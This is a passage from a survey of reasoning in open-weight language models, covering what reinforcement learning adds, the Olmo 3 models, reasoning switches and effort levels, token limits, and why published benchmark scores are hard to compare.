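Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than the small Llama model. Llama-3.1-70B, which is far larger, showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviors that already appear in successful answers, so it had little to strengthen in the small Llama.

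This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues next had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours. They fine-tuned the models on a small set of these solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved as much as Qwen, provided the examples included backtracking. Reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviours that helped, mainly backtracking and verification. When the examples had shown all four behaviours, the other two became rarer.

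Two further versions of the experiment tested whether the length and correctness of the chains mattered. When placeholder tokens replaced the reasoning in examples of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer text alone did not help. Examples with only wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the same behaviours. At this stage, the model needed to learn how to search, and it could learn from the rewards which searches succeed.

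Because examples made for Countdown might teach only that game, Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten. One version of this material came from pages with many of the four behaviours and the other from pages with almost none, but both had the same format. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on the first version matched the Qwen model of the same size, while the one trained on the second improved little. This is good evidence that the behaviours cause the improvement and that ordinary pretraining text can supply them, though it comes from only one game and models with 3 billion parameters.

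### Ten base models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied the same recipe to ten open base models from several families. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. The table gives accuracy before and after training, with AIME scores averaged over 32 runs.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
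| Mistral 7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
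| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model improved on GSM8K and MATH-500, including Llama and the smallest Qwen. Part of the weaker models' huge gains on GSM8K must come from learning to finish an answer properly, since base models often fail to stop or to follow instructions early in training. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.2%, still less than the 85.4% that Sprague and colleagues had measured for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

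This training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on AIME, but the same base model reached 50.4% after it was trained to imitate R1's chains of thought. The models trained on R1's chains had far more training data, but the contrast fits what Gandhi and colleagues found. Llama can learn to solve hard problems with long reasoning when it is trained on examples, but it seldom learns to do so without them.

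Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to track how often the models checked their work or backtracked. Mistral Small 24B hardly ever did so before training, but did so in about half of its answers afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B also began to check their work much more often. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already checked and backtracked before training, and this changed little even though their answers became somewhat longer. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of model-written text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Many of the first attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, so the "aha moments" they reported may often have been behaviour that the base model already showed.

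Longer answers did not always indicate better reasoning. Mistral 7B's answers often reached the length limit, but they were incoherent and mixed several languages. By contrast, DeepSeek-Math 7B's average accuracy more than tripled over 80 rounds of training, as its answers grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens.

Training failed when the problems were too hard for the model, as the advantage formula predicts. A strict reward for putting the answer in a box also held weaker models back. A model that rarely produces the box earns almost no reward for correct reasoning, so training does little to encourage exploration.

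### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning might not enable a model to solve anything new if it strengthens only what the base model already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

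With one attempt per question, the trained models were clearly ahead of the base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

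One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 olympiad problems, and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Accuracy, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Accuracy, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

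Accuracy rose while pass@256 fell, much as in Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 experiments. In the first 150 steps, accuracy more than doubled, and pass@256 on new problems fell by less than a point. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by 3 on new ones. By then the model was mostly learning the 2,000 training problems, so some of the later decline in pass@256 may come from training too long on too few problems.

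On MATH-500, Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and colleagues, who used different prompts and always took the most likely token, measured 64.6%. After reinforcement learning, the model's scores in the two studies were within four points of each other. Much of the gain that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from more reliable formatting and less random output.

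Yue and colleagues also listed which of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME each model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 and the trained one 19, all of which were among the 23. Of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one that the base model did not solve. For only two problems, they calculated how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found the answers typical of what the base model tends to write.

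By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled by training on R1's chains scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that copying a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning makes existing ones more reliable. Li and colleagues had made a similar point about fine-tuning in 2024.

### Lucky answers and later replies

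A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach right answers by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, after removing problems whose answers the model could guess without steps, they found a correct chain for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one.

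Their standard may have been lenient, because they print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of a correct chain even though it contains two errors. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The model uses a sound method and sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer of 73.

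In June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* made this objection its main argument. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a correct answer and a correct chain. By this measure, the trained models did better than their base models for every number of attempts, and the improvement appeared early in training. The result depends on how reliably a person or program can judge a chain. It also seems to conflict with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, in which correct chains were about as common for the base model as for the trained one, though those checks covered few problems.

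Evidence from before the dispute also suggests that training added ability. Zeng and colleagues had found that the trained Mistral Small 24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME and AMC problems for every number of attempts up to 128. Yue and colleagues tested models from the same project, but only from the Qwen and Llama families. Mistral had almost never checked its work before training, so it may have had more to learn than Qwen. That can't fully explain the difference, because Llama's base model, like Qwen's, overtook its trained version. Mistral's base model might also have caught up with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 on these contests.

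*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to extend what a model can solve, and attributes this to groups of sampled answers in which none is correct. Problems just beyond a model's ability would require new reasoning, but they produce no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The paper proposes a curriculum that controls the difficulty of the problems during training. If this diagnosis is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from the choice of problems and not from reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that better exploration or longer training might remove the limit.

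Model size could matter too. Yue and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero had 671 billion, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes scaling the same kind of training to a trillion.

Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its samples, the problem will usually count as solved under pass@256, but someone who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Training that raises the 1% to 50% barely changes pass@256 but makes the model useful for that problem. The experiments so far support the view that standard reinforcement learning on small open models mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, though they do not rule out that it can do more.

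### Olmo 3, a model with a public training history

These disputes are hard to settle because only the developers know what data the base models were trained on. Zeng and colleagues could only infer the origins of Qwen's behaviour from the behaviour itself. The Allen Institute for AI released *Olmo 3*, a fully open-source family of models, in November 2025. It published the training data, code and intermediate versions of the models as well as the final parameters, so researchers can look for the origin of a behaviour in the data.

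The family has a separate model for each path from the same base:

| Model | Parameters | How it relates to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3-Base | 7 and 32 billion | the base model itself |
| Olmo 3-Instruct | 7 billion | further training for conversation and quick answers |
| Olmo 3-Think | 7 and 32 billion | further training to write long chains of thought |
| Olmo 3-RL Zero | 7 billion | reinforcement learning directly on the base, as in R1-Zero |

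Ai2 reports that the Olmo 3 base model already does well at mathematics and programming, about as well as Qwen2.5 and other open-weight base models of its size. It learns to write long chains of thought in the further training that produces Olmo 3-Think. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3-Think came close to the performance of Qwen 3 32B, one of the best open-weight reasoning models of that size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

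Reinforcement learning, the last training stage, had not reached its limit at the first release of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Ai2 resumed it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek had reported for all of R1-Zero's training. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, from December 2025, gained more than 5 points on AIME, more than 4 on logic puzzles, and over 20 on IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. Only the length of the last stage changed, so the gains came from the additional reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy does not show, however, whether the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond its ability.

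Olmo 3-RL Zero allows a cleaner test of whether reinforcement learning can produce backtracking and verification without examples of them in the base model's training data. Researchers can search that data for chains of thought that contain these behaviours, remove them, and repeat the training. Gandhi and colleagues added such text to Llama's training, but they could not examine or change the data Llama had already been trained on.

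## 2025 to 2026: open models whose reasoning can be switched off or limited

The Olmo 3 family has one model for quick answers and another for long chains of thought. Earlier in 2025, Alibaba had combined both modes in Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Users can turn the long chain of thought on or off within the same model.

### How the switch works

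A program called a chat template adds markers to each conversation to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. With reasoning on, Qwen3 starts its reply with a "think" tag, writes its chain of thought, closes the tag and then gives its visible answer. With reasoning off, the template adds an empty pair of tags to the start of the reply and the model continues from there, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes.

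Qwen3 can answer without reasoning first only because its training included many such answers. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the largest models were first trained to reason at length, then fine-tuned on a mixture of examples. Some contained a long chain of thought that the model had written itself, and others had an empty pair of tags followed by a good short response. The short responses covered mathematics, programming, writing and translation. Many examples had the command "/think" or "/no_think" in the user's message, so users can switch modes in the middle of a conversation. The six smaller models learned both modes by distillation from the larger ones.

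The last stages of training taught Qwen3-32B to answer without reasoning, along with more general skills, but slightly lowered its 2024 AIME score with reasoning on, from 83.8% to 81.4%.

### Effort levels

Other models have several levels of effort. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models with low, medium and high levels and no off switch. A line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, sets the level. OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains at higher levels. These are some of the results, in percent, without tools such as a web browser:

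| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

On AIME, the small model at high effort beat the large one at medium effort, but it averaged more than 20,000 tokens per problem. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations about health, the small model scored highest at medium effort.

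A low effort setting can produce almost no reasoning. When *BiasTrace* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b at low effort on questions about social bias, the median chain of thought had zero tokens.

Developers now train effort levels in several ways, which Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarise. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI penalised chains that exceeded a token budget for the problem. For Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model an effort value during reinforcement learning and charged it for every token. In simplified form, the reward is

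reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − c × (number of tokens)

where c is smaller at higher effort. If c is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens cost 0.1, so they pay off only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 points. At a tenth of that price, a gain of just over one point is enough.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026, reasons by default, but its model card says that users can turn reasoning off or set the effort to low, medium or extra-high (the default). The effort setting apparently works by adding a sentence to the prompt, as edwardyoon79 noticed when proposing a correction to the model's template in *Update chat_template.jinja*.

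### Accuracy with reasoning on and off

Yang and colleagues tested all eight Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on. Each cell in the table below gives the two accuracies in that order. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with corrected errors. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Qwen3 model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.6 → 15.1 | 55.2 → 77.6 | 22.9 → 27.9 | 44.6 → 55.6 |
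| 1.7 billion | 9.8 → 36.8 | 73.0 → 93.4 | 28.6 → 40.1 | 64.4 → 73.9 |
| 4 billion | 19.1 → 65.6 | 84.8 → 97.0 | 41.7 → 55.9 | 77.3 → 83.7 |
| 8 billion | 20.9 → 67.3 | 87.4 → 97.4 | 39.3 → 62.0 | 79.5 → 87.5 |
| 14 billion | 23.3 → 70.4 | 90.0 → 96.8 | 54.8 → 64.0 | 82.0 → 88.6 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 21.6 → 70.9 | 89.8 → 98.0 | 54.8 → 65.8 | 84.1 → 89.5 |
| 32 billion | 20.2 → 72.9 | 88.6 → 97.2 | 54.6 → 68.4 | 85.7 → 90.9 |
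| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 24.7 → 81.5 | 91.2 → 98.0 | 62.9 → 71.1 | 89.2 → 92.7 |

Every model scored higher on all four benchmarks with reasoning on. The effect of model size on the gain depended on the difficulty of the test. On AIME, the gain grew from 12.5 points in the smallest model to 56.8 in the largest. On MATH-500, it shrank from 22.4 points to 6.8 because the larger models already solved most of the problems with reasoning off.

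In mathematics, a long chain of thought could make up for a model's much smaller size. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on AIME with reasoning on, while the largest model scored 24.7% with reasoning off. On GPQA and MMLU-Redux, which require more knowledge, the largest model with reasoning off scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning on.

Testing one model with reasoning switched on and off gives a cleaner comparison than testing two separate models. Both modes of a Qwen3 model use the same parameters, so their stored knowledge and their exposure to benchmark questions in training are the same. *MemoReason* (2026) compared two separate models and found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think scored 15 points higher than Olmo 3-Instruct on reasoning questions about real facts, but differences in their further training may account for part of that gap.

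However, turning reasoning off removes only the chain between the tags. The model can still write steps in its visible answer, as ordinary instruction-tuned models often do unasked, so the difference between the modes does not measure the CoT gain. Qwen3-32B scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with reasoning off, whereas none of the eight open models that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2024 scored above 24% on MATH when they answered directly. Better training is unlikely to explain all of that difference. The table therefore mostly compares a long chain with a short one, and in mathematics the gain over answering without any steps would probably be larger.

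Yang and colleagues also used different sampling settings in the two modes. With reasoning off, they penalized tokens that had already appeared, which might hinder calculations that reuse the same numbers. For one programming benchmark, they used a less restrictive prompt when reasoning was on.

### Newer models

Qwen published no scores for Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning off, but Sun and colleagues tested four other open-weight models from 2026 at each model's available reasoning settings. They ran every AIME problem ten times and every GPQA Diamond question four times. The table omits Inkling's medium setting, and a dash marks a setting the model did not have.

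| Model | AIME 2026, off | AIME, low | AIME, high | AIME, max | GPQA, off | GPQA, low | GPQA, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0 | – | 86.3 | 90.7 | 66.7 | – | 89.4 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7 | 89.0 | 90.7 | – | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 73.4 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

Most of the improvement came between reasoning off and high effort. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there between high and max effort are too small to mean much. DeepSeek V4 Flash almost reached its best score at low effort, while Inkling at low effort did no better on GPQA than with reasoning off.

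In the same study, turning reasoning off lowered the accuracy of two closed models by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 97% on AIME at their highest tested effort, but with reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7%. The most likely explanation is that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out its steps in the visible answer and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly did not.

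A model can also fail questions at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved a net 16 more questions by pass@4, but it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low effort. With so few attempts, some of these reversals must be due to chance. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure matched or beat the accuracy of always using the highest, with a median saving of 41.5% on GPQA. This method requires the kind of reliable answer check that benchmarks provide but most users lack.

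### Tasks where reasoning adds little or does harm

Independent tests of newer Qwen models suggest that reasoning does not always help small ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on questions about three-dimensional scenes, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Reasoning raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.4% to 67.0%, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.6% to 54.0%.

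Long chains of thought can also make models read language too literally. If someone says some guests have left, listeners usually infer that others are still there, though logic alone does not require it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that turning reasoning on weakened such inferences for "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models. Whether this counts as an error depends on the task, since the literal reading would be correct on a logic test.

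*MemoReason* found that gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on questions about real facts rose by 3.5 points from low to medium effort, then fell by 1.6 points at high effort. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that high effort improved the results of both gpt-oss models. The models also wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong, perhaps only because those questions were harder.

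### What happens at the token limit

Long chains of thought can exhaust a model's token limit. Willison (2026) describes this happening on his own computers in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. LM Studio, the program he used, limits the prompt and reply together to 8,192 tokens by default. At its default effort, Qwen3.8 27B used up the whole allowance on reasoning, even for mundane requests.

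After Willison raised the limit to 262,144 tokens, he asked the model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. It generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output in 21 minutes. With reasoning off, it generated 3,715 tokens in just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. He recommends starting with low reasoning effort or none.

On a benchmark, a limit of b tokens divides the answers into those that finish and those that the limit cuts off:

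accuracy(b) = F(b) × A₁(b) + (1 − F(b)) × A₂(b)

F(b) is the share of chains that finish within a limit of b tokens, A₁ is the accuracy of those chains, and A₂ is the accuracy of the chains that are cut off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured an A₁ of 99.0% and an A₂ of 31.8% on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens. If 60% of chains finish, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 99.0 + 0.4 × 31.8, or about 72%. At 128 tokens, nearly all the cut-off chains contained no answer, so A₂ was close to zero.

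The result also depends on how the scoring program treats a cut-off chain. Suppose a model finishes 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 of those 80 right.

- If the program counts the other 20 as wrong, the score is 72%.
- If it makes the model answer from its unfinished reasoning and 6 of the 20 answers are right, the score is 78%.
- If it leaves the 20 out, the score is 90%.

Qwen3 can use the second method. When the chain reaches the user's limit, a program stops it, adds a sentence saying that time is short, and closes the tag. The model then answers from the unfinished chain. Yang and colleagues did not train Qwen3 to do this but found that it could, presumably because it had learned to answer after both full and empty chains. On four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose smoothly as the limit increased to about 32,000 tokens.

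### Where accuracy levels off

Raising the token limit stops improving accuracy once nearly all chains finish within it. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected no answers and made one correct answer wrong.

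Accuracy on harder benchmarks levels off at higher token limits. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed eight models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. This limit cut off fewer than 1% of answers on MATH-500, but 7% to 11% of the four reasoning models' answers on AIME. For long agentic tasks, Qwen recommends allowing Qwen3.8 27B up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning alone.

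Allowing more reasoning can also help outside mathematics. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative game about a bomb, teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash models succeeded in 20.4% of games with reasoning off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. More teams acted in time with limited reasoning than with none, but the number of wrong actions did not fall.

A token limit that is too low can produce false findings. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on familiar and invented rules of logic. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar rule but 44% on an invented one, because the invented rule led to longer answers that the limit cut off. The lower score looked like a failure to learn new rules, but in the main tests GPT-4o scored 98% on the same familiar rule and 100% on the invented one.

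### When a partial chain is worse than none

A model can score lower with a cut-off chain of thought than with none. *Broken Chains* (2026) limited models to a fraction of their usual tokens on AIME problems. DeepSeek's model solved none of the problems with a tenth of its usual tokens. Gemini solved 67% without reasoning and 17% with a cut-off chain.

*S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 27B and several of Google's Gemma models on questions about images and video. The models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower in reasoning mode with the chain cut to zero tokens than with reasoning switched off. Using the empty chain as the baseline could therefore overstate how much a model gains from reasoning.

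Very long chains appear to reduce accuracy partly because harder questions tend to need them. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measured the accuracy of unfinished chains at intervals in two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell after about 2,000 tokens, as other studies had found. But chains for easy questions finish early and leave the group, so the remaining chains are increasingly for hard questions. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, this change in the group lowered accuracy by 16.8 points for the smaller model and 24.4 for the larger, while the chains that kept going improved with the extra tokens by an average of 8.5 and 20.0 points.

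### Token use in open and closed models

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared how many tokens open and closed models from mid-2025 used to answer the same questions. Closed models often hide their chains or show only a summary, so Nous Research counted the tokens that the developers billed for. The questions covered trivial facts (such as the capital of Australia), competition mathematics and logic puzzles.

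Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on the trivial questions, where Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest. It was narrower in mathematics and smallest on the logic puzzles. The extra tokens could make an open model cost more per question even when its price per token was lower.

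Open models do not need to write long chains of thought. The clearest example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 268 tokens of reasoning on an AIME problem about apple trees, while a later version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result once, whereas DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to an answer it had already found. Nous Research tested the models on only five trivial questions, six mathematics problems and a handful of puzzles, so the ratios between their token counts are rough. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

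### The Logic Chain Breaking Point

In November 2026, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on logic problems whose length they could control exactly. Seven were instruction-tuned models that could write at most 128 tokens. Nine were reasoning models with a limit of 6,144 or 8,192. Every problem used meaningless names and asked for one of three answers: True, False or Indeterminate. The test had three parts:

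1. In the first, the model had to follow a chain of rules of the form "if A then B". The chain had 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps.
2. In the second, the chain always had four steps, and the problem included 1 to 128 irrelevant rules.
3. In the third, the chain had five steps, and one statement contradicted a result in the middle of it. The expected answer was Indeterminate.

Islam and colleagues ran 20 problems for each condition, or 40 in the third part. They defined a model's breaking point as the first length at which its accuracy fell below 95%. In the table, "none" means that its accuracy never fell below 95%.

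| Model | Type | Breaking point, steps | Breaking point, irrelevant rules | Contradictions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | reasoning | none | 128 | 67.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | reasoning | none | 128 | 62.5 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | reasoning | 128 | 128 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | reasoning | none | none | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | reasoning | none | none | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | reasoning | 128 | 64 | 52.5 |
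| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, small computer | reasoning | none | none | 71.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger computer | reasoning | none | none | 47.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | reasoning | none | none | 72.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | instruction-tuned | none | 128 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | instruction-tuned | none | none | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction-tuned | none | 32 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | instruction-tuned | none | 128 | 0 |
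| Gemma 4 12B | instruction-tuned | none | none | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | instruction-tuned | none | none | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | instruction-tuned | none | none | 0 |

Length alone caused only two models to fail, both trained on R1's chains of thought, and only at 128 steps. Model type mattered most for contradictions, where every reasoning model did better than every instruction-tuned one. Model size explained little of the difference in performance. The two largest instruction-tuned models failed almost completely, and the small Gemma 4 E2B did about as well as gpt-oss-20b.

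The results for long chains are weaker than they look because the correct answer in the first two parts was always True. The instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly what a model that always answered True would score, which is 100% on both parts and 0% on contradictions. They also could not write out 128 steps in 128 tokens. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a balance of correct answers. They also note that the prompt had no instruction to answer Indeterminate when statements conflict, so some models may have detected a contradiction and still answered True.

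The two Phi-4 rows show how leaving out cut-off answers, as Islam and colleagues did, can inflate accuracy. On the smaller computer, only 7 of the 40 contradiction problems counted, because the model ran out of context on the others. It got five of the seven right, or 71.4%. Counting the other 33 as wrong would give 12.5%. On the larger computer, where it had more context, the model scored 47.5%.

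### Open-weight models in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so by this measure open models were about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level closed models had reached 177 days earlier.

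These figures compare only public releases, and companies may have had better unreleased models. The lag has varied without a clear trend. It was 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 came out and 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November.

Most current model families offer some control over reasoning. GLM-5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash have both an off switch and effort levels, while Kimi K3 has only effort levels. The table lists families that include models small enough for a single GPU.

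| Family | Parameters | Reasoning modes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion; 2.4 trillion (95 billion active) | on or off; low, medium or extra-high effort |
| Qwen3.5 | 2, 4, 9, 27 and 35 billion | on or off |
| Gemma 4 | sizes include 12 and 26 billion | on or off |
| gpt-oss | 21 and 117 billion | low, medium or high effort; no off switch |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | separate models with and without long chains |

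## 2023 to 2026: why published scores of open models are hard to compare

People choosing among these model families will probably start with published scores, which can differ by 20 points or more for the same model on the same benchmark. The scores depend on how the testers prompted the model, sampled its answers and read them. Some differences arise because answers are cut off at a token limit, or because models write steps unasked in direct-answer tests. Other causes are easier to miss because published tables rarely mention them.

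### Answers the scoring program could not read

The largest measured case of faulty answer extraction comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them for download. One of its six benchmarks, MATH-Hard, consisted of 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The prompt had five worked examples, and the model had to finish with a set sentence that began "Final answer is". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the scoring program could fail at each of its three stages:

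| Stage | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | The set sentence was missing, so the program found no answer. |
| Convert it to a formula | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The program kept only the 0. |
| Compare it with the reference | 1/3 and 0.333333 | The program treated them as different numbers. |

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this program with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, mainly because these models usually put their answers in a box, which the old program could not read. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking,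 the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Users had noticed the problem earlier. In July 2024, the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored only 2.72% on this test. Sprague and colleagues measured 64.4% for the same model on MATH as a whole, and harder problems alone could hardly explain the gap. An older version of the leaderboard had similar trouble with GSM8K. According to a user's post, *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard*, the WizardMath models scored between 2% and 12% there, while their developers had reported 64% and 81% for two of them. Some of the answers on the leaderboard stopped before they were complete.

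Extraction errors can distort the CoT gain in either direction. A direct answer contains little besides the answer, whereas a chain of thought may end with an answer phrased in the model's own words. A strict extraction rule will then miss more of the chain-of-thought answers, making the gain look too small. On StrategyQA in 2022, the gain looked too large because most of text-davinci-002's apparent improvement came from direct answers that could not be read as yes or no.

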